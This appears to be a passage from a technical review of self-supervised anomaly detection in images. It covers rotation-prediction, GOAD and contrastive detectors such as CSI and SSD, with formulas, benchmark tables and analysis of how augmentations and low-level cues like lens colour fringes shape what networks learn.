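A network trained to spot mirrored "8"s learns little, because an "8" looks much the same in a mirror. A "3" does change, because its open side moves from left to right, but training on "8"s didn't require the network to detect open sides. It separates "3"s from "8"s only a little better than chance. When the network is trained on "3"s instead, the open side is the obvious cue. An "8" has no open side, so the network can't tell the original from its mirror image, and this failure marks the "8" as unfamiliar.

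The network learns the differences that the transformations create in the normal images. Its features may leave out anything else that distinguishes a "3" from an "8", because the network can solve the task without it.

Golan and El-Yaniv expected the third experiment to work because the network can tell a shifted "8" from an unshifted one. That alone does not explain how the network detects a "3" as an anomaly, since a "3" moves just as visibly and one can see that a digit has moved without knowing which digit it is. The unfamiliar strokes must have disturbed the network's answers anyway. So an anomaly can be detected even if it contains the cue that solves the task.

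They also adjusted the pixels of an image of a "0" in 200 small steps to raise its score from a detector network trained on "3"s. The "0" came to resemble a "3", while real "3"s hardly changed when adjusted the same way. So on MNIST, the score responds to the shape of the normal digit. This is weaker evidence about photographs, because digits have almost no texture or colour that the score could respond to instead.

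### Results on photographs

In the main experiments, Golan and El-Yaniv treated each class of a dataset in turn as normal and all the other classes as anomalies. The table gives the mean AUROC in per cent. The twenty CIFAR-100 groups are broad categories, such as fish or furniture.

| Data | 72 transformations | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0 | 64.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 78.7 | 63.1 |
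| Fashion-MNIST | 93.5 | 92.8 |
| Cats and dogs | 88.8 | 52.5 |

The detector's results varied widely between classes. It scored 95.7% on cars and 95.5% on horses, while a one-class support vector machine on raw pixels scored 51.3% and 52.6%. On aeroplanes the detector scored 74.7%, about the same as the 74.9% from a support vector machine on features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. In CIFAR-100, the detector scored 93.8% on trees and 92.1% on people, but only 65.0% on insects, 59.1% on household electrical devices and 58.0% on invertebrates other than insects. The support vector machine on raw pixels did better on this last group, at 65.0%.

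Golan and El-Yaniv attribute the weak groups' results to the variety within them. Variety can't be the whole reason, since one of the vehicle groups combines bicycles, buses and trains and still reached 90.7%. The results may also depend on how consistently the objects are oriented. Cars, horses, trees and people nearly always appear upright, with the ground below them, while a beetle on a leaf or a crab seen from above can face any way. An aeroplane in an empty sky can also vary more in orientation than a car. Nobody in these experiments measured how consistently each class is oriented, so this explanation remains a guess, but the failures described below support it.

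### Adding shifts, and measuring distances

Two later detectors kept the idea and changed the details. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, combined four rotations with shifts of 8 pixels in either direction, or none, along each axis. That gives 36 copies of each image. Their network has three separate outputs, for the rotation r, the vertical shift s and the horizontal shift t, and the normality score adds up its confidence in all three:

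n(x) = Σᵣ Σₛ Σₜ [p_rot(r | z) + p_vert(s | z) + p_horiz(t | z)],

where z is the copy of x made with r, s and t. If the network recognises the rotation of a copy but mistakes its shift, the copy still earns part of the score.

On CIFAR-10 this method reached 90.1%, compared with 83.3% for rotation alone and 87.3% for a classifier trained with a large collection of outside images as examples of anomalies. On 30 ImageNet classes, where the images are much larger, rotation alone reached 65.3%. Adding shifts raised this to 77.9%, and adding a self-attention module to rotation alone raised it to 81.6%. The full system, which also predicted whether an image had been resized, reached 85.7%.

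Hendrycks and colleagues added the self-attention module so that the network could learn shape more easily and compare regions across the whole image. The 16-point gain suggests that such comparisons help and that local shading alone is not enough. However, they also report that another architecture change, which did not have this purpose, raised the AUROC from 65.3% to 77.5%. Much of the gain from self-attention may therefore come from a better network.

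Bergman and Hoshen objected to the way these detectors use the classifier's probabilities. The probabilities must add up to 100% even for an image unlike anything in training, so the network may give an anomaly a confident answer for no good reason. Their own detector, GOAD, measures distances instead. It learns features f(z) in which the copies made with each transformation m gather around a centre cₘ. Training pulls each copy towards its own centre until it is closer to that centre than to any other by a set margin. The probability of transformation m is then

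P(m | z) = (exp(−‖f(z) − cₘ‖²) + ε) / (Σₖ exp(−‖f(z) − cₖ‖²) + Mε),

where M is the number of transformations and ε is a small constant. The anomaly score is −Σₘ log P(m | Tₘ(x)).

The constant ε matters for images far from every centre. Suppose an unfamiliar image lies at squared distances of 100 and 102 from two centres. Without ε, the formula gives the nearer one a probability of 88%, even though the image is far from both. With ε set to one millionth, both exponentials are negligible by comparison, so each transformation gets 50%, which is the right answer when the network has no basis for choosing between them.

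GOAD reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) later re-ran these detectors, all with a ResNet-18, while testing their own contrastive method.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 AUROC, original | Re-run with ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 83.3 | 88.4 |
| Rotation and shifts | 90.1 | 89.8 |
| GOAD | 88.2 | 85.1 |

In the re-run, the advantage of adding shifts shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.4, and GOAD falls behind plain rotation. Differences of a few points between these methods are therefore weak evidence of which one learns better features. All of them still outperform the older methods, which mostly stay below 66%.

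GOAD also works on data with no orientation, such as tables of numbers. Bergman and Hoshen replace flips and rotations with random linear maps, Tₘ(x) = Wₘx, where each Wₘ is a matrix of random numbers, and the network learns to tell which matrix has multiplied a record. On records of simulated network traffic, the detector found 98.9% of the attacks when it flagged as many records as there were attacks. *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) used an ordinary classifier in place of the distances and got 95.0% on the same data. Its results on three other tables were similar to or slightly better than GOAD's, and it concluded that the distances are not necessary. Random matrices did not perform competitively on images, because they scramble the arrangement of pixels that convolutional networks depend on.

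### When the anomaly is a close relative

Jézéquel, Vu and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-grained anomaly detection via multi-task self-supervision*, tested the main assumption by tracking, during training, how accurately a network solved its pretext task on normal images and on anomalies. If the two accuracies stay close, the task can't be used to distinguish anomalies from normal images, however well the network has learned it.

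A task fails to separate anomalies from normal images if it is too hard, because the network guesses on both, or too easy, because the network solves it with generic features that work on almost any picture. Recognising vertical shifts turned out to be too easy. Predicting rotation worked better on CIFAR-10, where the other classes are quite different objects. But it failed on Caltech-Birds, a collection of 200 bird species in which one species is normal and the rest are anomalies. As with the hound breeds, a network can tell which way is up without using the markings that distinguish one species from another.

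Accuracy is a blunt measure for this purpose. A network can name the rotation correctly for every bird and still be slightly less sure about the unfamiliar ones, and the AUROC picks up such differences in confidence. Detection on Caltech-Birds was indeed better than chance, but poor for the original method:

| Method | Caltech-Birds AUROC |
|---|---|
| 72 transformations | 66.6 |
| One-class support vector machine | 76.3 |
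| Rotation and shifts | 77.6 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 78.5 |
| Rotation, shifts and jigsaw puzzle | 83.2 |

In the jigsaw task, a program cuts the image into nine pieces and arranges them in one of three fixed orders, and the network has to identify the order. Jézéquel and colleagues added it to make the network learn finer, more local features. It helped more when the anomalies were subtler, cutting the remaining error (the distance from 100%) by 13% on CIFAR-100, 25% on the birds, and 31% on a set of videos of real and faked faces. A printed photograph of a face is upright just as a real face is, so orientation does little to help a detector tell them apart. With the threshold set to reject 5% of real faces, rotation and shifts let through 77.5% of the fakes, and adding the jigsaw task reduced this to 39.1%.

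Plumage is part of the semantic content that distinguishes bird species, and a task that rewards only the outline misses it. Jézéquel and colleagues went further in their follow-up, dropping rotation and giving the network separate tasks for structure, colour and texture.

Classification shows the same weakness, since solving the pretext task does not guarantee features that distinguish the categories. *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains* (2020) trained networks on several pretext tasks and then tested how well their features could be used to classify images. Networks can learn to predict rotation on datasets of aircraft models and bird species because photographers show both the right way up. Yet on these two datasets, every self-supervised method in the study had less than half the accuracy of training with labels.

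### When nothing is upright

Rotation prediction also breaks down when the normal images have no upright pose. A short calculation shows why. Let p(x) be how common an image x is among the normal data, and let x₉₀, x₁₈₀ and x₂₇₀ be the same image after a turn. By Bayes' rule, a network that has learned the task perfectly gives the correct rotation of any copy of x the probability

p(x) / [p(x) + p(x₉₀) + p(x₁₈₀) + p(x₂₇₀)].

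If normal images are equally common in all four positions, this equals one quarter for every one of them. There is then nothing to learn, and the score is no better than a guess. *Discriminative Multi-level Reconstruction under Compact Latent Space for One-Class Novelty Detection* (2020) reaches the same conclusion and also covers shifts, proving that a rotation detector fails completely if turning or shifting a normal image always produces another normal image. *Visual Anomaly Detection for Images* notes that a single symmetrical object can also cause problems.

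Textures come close to this case. Tack and colleagues treated a collection of texture photographs as normal and pictures of textiles as anomalies. Adding rotation to their contrastive detector made it worse on these images, while adding Gaussian noise made it better. Guo, Song and Ma (2022), in *Self-Supervised Texture Image Anomaly Detection By Fusing Normalizing Flow and Dictionary Learning*, also found that rotation prediction did badly on repeating textures, and they attributed this to the pictures having no subject.

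*CutPaste* (2021) reports a mean AUROC of 73.1% for rotation prediction in detecting factory defects in photographs. A network trained to recognise thin artificial scars on the images reached 85.0%, and one trained to recognise patches cut from one place and pasted in another reached 90.9%. The paper attributes some of rotation prediction's failures to objects such as screws, which lie at all angles in the photographs. Scratches on upright objects are also a problem, because they don't make the orientation harder to predict.

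Orientation can also determine whether an object is defective. In MVTec-AD, a standard set of industrial photographs, normal transistors always have the same orientation, and a rotated one counts as defective. *SubspaceAD* (2026) tests a detector that relies on a pretrained network and a handful of normal examples. Randomly rotating those examples hurt performance on transistors because it presented the defect as normal.

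### From a high score to semantic features

Several papers infer that predicting rotation teaches a network about objects because networks trained this way detect unfamiliar ones well. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that predicting rotation requires information about shape, using a zebra as an example. *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Visual Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared six pretext tasks, including jigsaw puzzles, colouring and filling in missing regions, and found that rotation had the highest average AUROC on ImageNet images. It concludes that rotation captures both high-level and low-level characteristics of objects, while the other tasks mainly capture low-level ones. But a ranking of detectors does not show which features the networks used, and the jigsaw puzzle outperformed rotation on Fashion-MNIST.

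The formula above compares an image with rotated versions of itself, so the image's rarity in the normal data cancels out. Suppose a detector trained on dogs is shown a cat, and cats are a million times rarer than dogs in its training data. If upright cats are still a thousand times more common in that data than cats in each of the other three orientations, the ideal network gives the correct rotation a probability of 1,000/1,003, or 99.7%. A perfect rotation predictor would therefore pass the cat as normal. The method works only because real networks generalise imperfectly, or because the anomaly lacks the cues the network uses to predict orientation.

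Results from Tack and colleagues allow a rough check of the second possibility. The researchers trained a single rotation detector on unlabeled images from 30 ImageNet classes and tested it on images from eight other datasets.

| Unfamiliar images | Rotation detector, AUROC |
|---|---|
| Textures | 89.9 |
| Flowers | 87.2 |
| Dogs | 77.2 |
| Birds | 76.5 |
| Food | 72.7 |
| Mixed objects | 70.9 |
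| Cats and dogs | 70.0 |
| Scenes | 52.6 |

Textures, which have no upright pose, are the easiest to detect. Scenes are the hardest, and the detector barely beats chance on them. On the whole, the ranking seems to reflect how hard it is to find "up" in a picture more than how unfamiliar its content is. A bedroom or a street differs from most single objects at least as much as a flower does, but it has a floor or a road at the bottom and light from above, so a network can probably tell which way up it is without having seen anything similar. Food fits this explanation less well, because a plate seen from above, like a texture, has no clear orientation, yet food is harder to detect than birds.

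The results for cats and dogs are the best evidence that missing cues don't explain every detection. In the MNIST experiment, a missing cue helped in only one direction. The detector for "3"s caught the "8"s, but the detector for "8"s mostly missed the "3"s. If cats were simply harder to orient than dogs, say because they curl up more, a detector trained on dogs should catch cats, but one trained on cats should tend to miss dogs. Golan and El-Yaniv found no such asymmetry. Their detector reached 88.3% with cats as the normal class and 89.2% with dogs. Each network must have learned to tell which way is up from features specific to its own animal.

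The network may be relying on the muzzle and ears, or on the way light falls on a certain kind of fur. GOAD successfully used random matrices as its transformations on network traffic, which shows that predicting transformations can expose departures from the normal data even when there are no objects or shapes to learn. A network that recognised "up" from the shading of a dog's coat could fail on cats, and one trained on cats could fail on dogs. These two networks could have the same AUROCs as a pair that recognised faces.

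## What does contrastive learning add, and why do augmentations decide the result?

A rotation detector compares an image only with rotated copies of itself, so an unfamiliar animal can pass as normal if the network correctly predicts its orientation. Contrastive learning also compares each image with other images. This rewards the network for encoding differences unrelated to orientation, such as a pair of glasses on an upright face. The augmentations largely determine which differences it encodes.

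### The loss for one pair and one other image

Most of the detectors in this section use SimCLR. Let z and z⁺ be the network's vectors for two altered copies of the same photograph, and let z₁, z₂ and so on be the vectors for copies of the other photographs in the batch. The loss for z is

L = −log [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σₖ exp(s(z, zₖ)/τ) ) ].

Here s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss, and is usually 0.5 in these experiments.

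Suppose two crops of one dog photograph have a similarity of 0.9, and the only other photograph has a similarity of 0.1 to the first crop. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponentials are exp(1.8) = 6.05 and exp(0.2) = 1.22. The second crop gets a share of 6.05/7.27, or 83%, and the loss is 0.18. If both images were equally similar to the first crop, the share would be 50% and the loss 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the network match the two crops despite their different framing and colours.

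This is a problem for a detector that trains only on dogs, because the other photograph also shows a dog and the loss pushes the two apart. In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) point out that with enough other images, the loss is lowest when the vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, so any cat's vector would have a dog's close by. They measured how far the vectors of various networks were from an even spread, and this distance had a correlation of 0.91 with the detector's AUROC. With large batches, the spread was nearly even, and detection from the network's final output was only slightly better than guessing.

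Sohn and colleagues found two partial remedies. The first is to use small batches, which contain fewer other dogs to push each dog away from. A batch size of 32 worked best, although contrastive learning for classification usually benefits from very large batches. The second is to take the features from an earlier layer. SimCLR computes its loss on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, and the even spread affects the features entering this head less than the vectors leaving it.

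### From features to a score

The network does not output a verdict, so a detector needs a rule for turning features into a score. Tack and colleagues multiply the similarity to the nearest training image by the length of the vector:

n(x) = maxₘ s(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖,

where xₘ runs over the training images. This is a normality score. It does not need the whole training set, since a set of cluster centres 1% as large gave almost the same results.

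It is surprising that length helps, because cosine similarity ignores it. Tack and colleagues suspect that lengthening a vector is an easy way for the network to keep the angle between two copies of an image small. Another possible reason is geometric. The quickest way to change a vector's angle is to push it sideways, which also lengthens it slightly, so images that resemble many training images may end up with long vectors after many pushes. Consistent with this, *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that after training on CIFAR-10, vectors were only slightly shorter for new CIFAR-10 images than for the training images, but much shorter for images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other categories. If this explanation is right, length measures how familiar an image is, but the familiar part could be a texture just as well as a face.

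In one-class tests by Tack and colleagues, length alone scored 92.7% on CIFAR-10, similarity alone scored 90.1%, and their product scored 93.3%. The gap between length and similarity was wider on 30 ImageNet classes, where length scored 88.6% and similarity scored 83.2%.

Sohn and colleagues separate the two stages completely. They first train the features, then discard the pretext task and fit a simple model to the features of the normal images. One such model is a one-class support vector machine. Another is kernel density estimation, which gives a new image credit for every training image near it:

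n(x) = (1/γ) log Σₘ exp(−γ ‖f(x) − f(xₘ)‖²),

where f(x) is the feature vector and γ sets how quickly the credit falls with distance. The table gives AUROCs from their experiments, all scored by kernel density estimation except in the second row. In the last column, faces without glasses are normal and faces with glasses are anomalies.

| Features | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, 20 groups | Fashion-MNIST | Cats and dogs | Glasses |
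|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 60.5 | 58.7 | 89.4 | 50.8 | 57.3 |
| Rotation, scored by its own classifier | 86.8 | 80.3 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 51.4 |
| Rotation, same features | 89.3 | 81.9 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 77.4 |
| Rotation, with projection head | 91.3 | 84.1 | 95.8 | 86.4 | 69.5 |
| Contrastive | 89.0 | 82.4 | 93.6 | 87.7 | 84.6 |
| Contrastive, rotated copies as separate images | 92.4 | 86.5 | 94.5 | 89.6 | 85.6 |

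The first row shows results for an untrained network, a comparison that many studies leave out. On Fashion-MNIST, random weights already reach 89.4%, so a score in the nineties is weak evidence of what the network learned in training. On cats and dogs, random weights perform at chance, so nearly all accuracy above that level comes from training.

A face with glasses is as easy to orient as one without, so the rotation classifier scores only 51.4% at telling them apart. Switching the scoring rule to density estimation on the same classifier's features raises the score to 77.4%, which shows that the features do distinguish the two kinds of face. Contrastive features do better still, which fits the idea that telling faces apart requires more detail than telling which way up they are. But on CIFAR-10, plain contrastive learning does worse than rotation prediction with a projection head.

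In another experiment, Sohn and colleagues included some anomalies in the training images. Rotation features got worse, while contrastive features improved as long as the final one-class model was fitted to clean images. The rotation task gives an upright cat and an upright dog the same label, whereas the contrastive task requires the network to tell them apart.

They also traced which pixels most influenced the scores. For the contrastive detector, the heatmaps highlight dogs' faces and the glasses themselves. For the rotation classifier, they sometimes highlight irrelevant things, such as a human face in the background. This is some of the more direct evidence that a detector can respond to the right part of a picture. However, it comes from a small number of example images, and when a muzzle is highlighted, the detector could be responding to its fur as easily as its shape.

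### Treating a rotated dog as a different dog

Tack and colleagues' contrastive detector, CSI (contrasting shifted instances), rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees before the usual augmentation and treats the four versions as different images in the batch. Two crops of an upright dog must still match each other, but they must not match crops of the same dog on its side. A second output layer is trained to predict the rotation, and the total loss is the sum of the contrastive and rotation losses, weighted equally.

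At test time the program rotates the new image by the same four angles. It compares each version with training images rotated by the same amount, using the score based on similarity and length, and adds the rotation layer's output for the correct rotation. It averages the result over random crops and colour changes. Using 40 samples per image instead of 4 raises the CIFAR-10 result from 92.2% to about 94%.

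| Data, one class normal at a time | CSI | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 89.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 91.6 | 85.7 |

The earlier results all come from detectors that predict rotations and shifts. CSI improves on those detectors most where they were weak. It scores 81.5% on invertebrates other than insects, where Golan and El-Yaniv's detector scored 58.0%, and 81.9% on household electrical devices, up from 59.1%. On the scenes that a rotation detector could barely distinguish from 30 classes of ImageNet objects (52.6%), CSI scores 78.3%, probably because it also compares them with the training images.

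Tack and colleagues also trained networks with parts of the loss removed. On CIFAR-10, rotation classification alone gave 88.6%, plain SimCLR 87.9%, SimCLR with rotated copies as separate images 91.6%, and the full loss 94.3%. The network trained with the full loss still reaches 93.8% when scored by its rotation layer alone, about five points higher than the network trained only on rotation. Contrastive training, which teaches the network to tell images apart, therefore seems to change the features the rotation layer uses as well as providing a second score.

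How well CSI separates two classes can depend heavily on which one is normal. Golan and El-Yaniv's detector separated cats from dogs about equally well whichever animal was normal. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, CSI scores 90.3% against cats when trained on dogs, but only 67.0% against dogs when trained on cats. It scores 69.0% against horses when trained on deer, and 94.2% against deer when trained on horses. Horses were among the easiest classes for rotation detectors, so one possible reason is that an upright horse does well on the rotation part of the score even when the network wasn't trained on horses. The results for each pair give only the combined score, so they can't confirm this.

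The same breakdown suggests that smooth metal bodies are a better guess than sky for what the aeroplane detector classifies as normal. If it relied mainly on sky, birds should be among its hardest anomalies, but it scores 95.8% against birds and only 74.1% against cars. Many of the birds may be on the ground, though, which would weaken this evidence.

### The same alteration, ignored or detected

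The most informative experiments by Tack and colleagues change only the role of an augmentation. They started from plain SimCLR, which crops, mirrors, recolours and sometimes removes the colour from images, and reaches 87.9% on CIFAR-10. They then added one more alteration and treated altered and unaltered copies either as the same image, so the network must learn to ignore the alteration, or as different images, so it must detect the alteration, as CSI does with rotation.

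| Added alteration | Network must ignore it | Network must detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled tiles | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Cutout (part of the image masked) | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Sobel filter (mainly edges remain) | 85.0 | 88.3 |

Rotation lowers the score by 11.4 points when the model is trained to treat a rotated image, such as a dog on its side, as the same thing as the upright original, and raises it by 6.4 points when the model is trained to treat the two as different. The photographs and the architecture are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the designer chose to use rotation before training.

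Shuffling tiles keeps most of the texture and colour but destroys the arrangement of the parts. If the detector relied on fur alone, learning to ignore this arrangement should have done little harm, but performance fell by 14.8 points. This drop is better evidence than a high AUROC that the score depends on how the parts of a picture are arranged, though the arrangement may be simple, such as a light patch above a dark one.

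Removing SimCLR's standard augmentations also lowers the AUROC, to 78.8% without colour changes, 78.4% without conversion to grey, and 55.7% without cropping, which is no better than the untrained network of Sohn and colleagues. A likely reason is that two uncropped copies of a photograph have the same layout, apart from an occasional mirroring, so a network can match them by a few coarse patches of light and dark. Cropping makes this harder, because one copy may show a dog's muzzle and the other its hind leg. But unless the program also changes the colours, the network can match the crops by the brown of the dog and the green of the lawn behind it. A network that can rely on such easy solutions may not learn other features at all.

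Tack and colleagues suggest choosing the alteration that the network must detect by picking the one that plain SimCLR scores as most abnormal. They trained SimCLR on normal images, then measured how well it separated these from their altered versions. Rotation came first (85.2%) and shuffling second (83.8%), and these two also gave the largest gains. The rule is less reliable in the middle of the ranking, where cutout comes third but helps less than noise or blur. The rule has the advantage of requiring no anomalies, whereas choosing augmentations by their results on a labelled test set would let those labels influence the design.

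The rule can also explain why rotation hurt CSI on textures while noise helped. A rotated texture is still a normal texture, so it is a poor substitute for an anomaly.

Sohn and colleagues explain the benefit of rotated copies differently. They argue that the copies take up room on the sphere, which crowds the upright dogs into a smaller region and leaves more space where a cat can stand out. The copies need not resemble anomalies for this to work. Their results with mirrored copies support this explanation. A mirrored dog is still a normal dog, yet treating mirrored copies as separate images gave 90.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.0% for plain contrastive learning in their main experiments. They also trained on CIFAR-10 images that had already been rotated at random. Rotation prediction fell to 60.7%, as expected when the images have no consistent upright orientation, but contrastive learning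 with rotated copies still reached 92.4%.

These results seem to conflict with the texture experiment, where rotation did harm. Unlike the method of Sohn and colleagues, CSI is also trained to predict which rotation was applied, which is impossible for a texture with no upright pose. That could account for the difference, but testing it would require running CSI on textures without its rotation layer.

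### Does more class information mean better detection?

Tack and colleagues also ran linear probes on networks trained without labels on all of CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 90.48% with SimCLR features and 90.19% with CSI features. CSI is the better detector, but by this measure its features contain no more information about the ten classes than SimCLR's. The comparison is imperfect because the detection scores of 87.9% and 94.3% come from networks that each trained on a single class.

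Poor features do hurt, however. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, varied the temperature in the contrastive loss and measured both classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 and detection of CIFAR-100 images:

| Temperature | Accuracy | Detection, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.01 | 76.7 | 71.6 |
| 0.1 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 90.5 | 89.5 |

Here the two measures rise together. A network that classifies the familiar classes poorly is also a bad detector, but among networks that classify them about equally well, some other factor determines which is the better detector. One candidate is whether the features also record differences that don't help to name the familiar classes, such as which way a frog is facing.

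### Near and far anomalies

Detection also depends on how close the anomalies are to the normal data. Sehwag and colleagues' detector, SSD, trains SimCLR on unlabelled images of many classes and scores new images by their Mahalanobis distance from a single centre. They chose this distance because it gives less weight to the directions in which features vary most, and in CIFAR-10 those directions were the least helpful for spotting CIFAR-100 images. The table compares SSD with a rotation detector and with a network trained on labels and scored by the same kind of distance.

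| Normal data | Anomalies | Rotation | SSD | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 97.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 94.4 | 94.9 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 50.1 | 69.6 | 55.3 |

House numbers are easy for all three. All three struggle when CIFAR-100 is normal and CIFAR-10 supplies the anomalies, because one of the hundred varied categories nearly always contains something that resembles a cat or a lorry. SSD does best of the three there, but the comparison overstates its advantage, since the labelled network reaches 78.0% when scored by classification confidence instead of distance. *Is it all a cluster game?* (2022) likewise found SimCLR ahead with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and labels ahead with the roles reversed. According to *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*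 (2024), labels usually help when the score is the distance to near neighbours.

Like the labelled networks that Li and colleagues tested, SSD had features containing useful information that the distance score did not use. Sehwag and colleagues raised the 69.6% to 78.3% by also measuring the distance to five example images from each of the ten anomalous classes, and with 1,000 examples they reached 89.4%.

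Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine contrastive learning with labels. They illustrate why with a toy example of two classes of points in a plane. If the horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes, a classifier can discard the vertical one and then miss anomalies that differ only vertically. A contrastive loss trains the model to distinguish individual points, so the model keeps both coordinates. In this example, the contrastive loss raises the AUROC from 0.67 to 1.00.

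To measure how near an anomaly is, they train five classifiers on the normal and anomalous classes together, with labels for both. The confusion log probability of a set of n anomalies is

CLP = log [ (1/n) Σₓ Σₖ cₖ(x) ],

where cₖ(x) is the average probability that the five classifiers give to normal class k. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, leopards have a CLP of −1.93, which means that the classifiers put about 15% of their probability on normal classes such as cat and dog. For oak trees the CLP is −5.34, or about half a per cent. The measure reflects what classifiers find visually confusing, which need not match what a person would call a similar kind of thing.

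Contrastive training helped most with near anomalies, adding 18 points of AUROC for images with a CLP above −5. Winkens and colleagues also compared it with label smoothing, which trains a classifier to be slightly less than fully certain and so makes the features of each class cluster more tightly.

| Training | CIFAR-100 normal, CIFAR-10 anomalous | CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 anomalous | CIFAR-10 normal, house numbers anomalous |
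|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.9 | 81.1 | 96.7 |
| Labels + contrastive | 72.1 | 90.9 | 98.8 |
| Labels + smoothing | 74.1 | 90.8 | 99.2 |
| Labels + both | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |

Smoothing alone helps about as much as contrastive training alone, although it gives the network no new task and no new information about objects. So some of what looks like richer content may be a tidier arrangement of the features, which helps on a distance-based score. Using both helps somewhat more than using either alone, so contrastive training contributes something that smoothing does not.

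The worst remaining errors were mostly pickup trucks and buses. The network had trained on cars and lorries, and it rated several pickup trucks as more normal than at least 86% of the normal test images. These ratings are hard to attribute to a failure to recognise what the images show. Pickup trucks are anomalies here only because CIFAR-10's compilers left them out of the truck category, and the network could not learn that from unlabelled photographs. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) warns more broadly that detectors trained without labels do poorly when the anomalies are close to the normal data.

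### Do augmentations strip away the surface or add knowledge?

These results can be interpreted in two ways. The first is that augmentations remove low-level variation. After the framing and colours have been changed, the two copies share mostly the object, so a network that matches them must have learned something about it. The collapse without cropping and the drop without colour changes both fit this interpretation.

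That explanation is incomplete, because forcing the network to ignore more of the surface can make detection worse. A Sobel filter removes most of the colour and shading and keeps the outlines. Training the network to treat the filtered picture and the original as the same image should push it towards shape, but detection fell from 87.9% to 85.0%. Training it to ignore noise also lowered the score. Detection evidently depended partly on the surface detail that this training taught the network to discard.

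Contrastive features remain sensitive to surface detail. Sohn and colleagues trained on small patches of factory photographs and detected defects with an AUROC of 80.2% using plain contrastive learning, and 86.5% when they treated rotated copies as separate images. The defects are mostly sensory anomalies, which a purely semantic representation should miss.

On the other reading, augmentations carry the designer's knowledge of which differences matter. Designers know that a dog in a dim room is still a dog, so they train the network to ignore colour changes, and they know that animals usually stand on their feet, so they train it to detect rotations. This explains why the same alteration can help or hurt depending on whether the network learns to ignore it or detect it, and why a good choice for dogs is a bad one for textures. It also implies that the standard recipe can remove information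 the task needs. For example, training a network to ignore hue makes it harder to detect green tomatoes as anomalies among red ones.

The second reading explains more of the ablations, but it doesn't make the features any less semantic. The designer never specifies what a muzzle is, so the network has to learn features that survive cropping and recolouring, and for photographs of animals these seem to include the arrangement of the parts. But if the augmentations are wrong for the task, the same training produces features that don't capture what the task needs. Whether any choice of augmentations can guarantee the right features is a theoretical question.

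Researchers still train detectors in this way. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) builds on the scores from CSI, and *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) groups SimCLR features of unlabelled images into a graph of clusters. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026) applies the method of Sohn and colleagues to finding rare malignant cells. It trains only on normal cells and uses strongly altered copies of them as substitutes for abnormal ones. Rotation, which was so useful for photographs of dogs, doesn't help here because a rotated healthy cell still looks like a normal healthy cell. Someone who knows what malignant cells look like has to judge which alterations resemble disease and which only resemble the effects of a different stain or poor microscope focus.

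## Can the training task be solved with low-level cues?

A training task can sometimes be solved with low-level cues, which its designers may not have anticipated. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut pairs of patches from photographs and trained a network to predict where the second patch lay relative to the first. With eight possible positions, random guessing is right 12.5% of the time. They hoped the network would learn about objects, because knowing what cats look like, for example, makes it easy to place a cat's eye relative to its ear.

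"Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" trains a network to predict where one image patch lies relative to another. The network could do this without recognizing objects, by following a line or a texture from one patch into the next. To prevent this, the paper leaves a gap of half a patch's width between the two and moves each patch by up to 7 pixels at random. Even so, for some patches, the patches with the most similar features came from the same position in other photographs, regardless of content.

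The cause was the camera lens, which bends light of different colours by slightly different amounts. In some cameras, this makes the green part of the picture slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, leaving thin green and magenta fringes along edges. The fringes vary with the distance and direction from the centre of the picture. A network that detects them can locate each patch in the photograph, and so determine the patches' relative position, without recognising the objects they show.

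To check this, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict a patch's coordinates. Its accuracy was poor overall, but on the tenth of the photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then tried two remedies. One multiplies the red, green and blue values of every pixel by the matrix

B = I − aᵀa / (aaᵀ), with a = (−1, 2, −1),

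which removes the difference between green and magenta. A pure green pixel (0, 1, 0) becomes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and a magenta one (1, 0, 1) becomes (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), so both turn grey. The other remedy replaces two of the three colour channels with noise. With the matrix, the error on the best tenth rose to 0.321. The remaining advantage over guessing need not come from fringes, since sky is usually near the top of a photograph and grass near the bottom. A later paper, *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017), blurs only the colour information and keeps the brightness sharp, which hides the fringes but preserves more of the colour.

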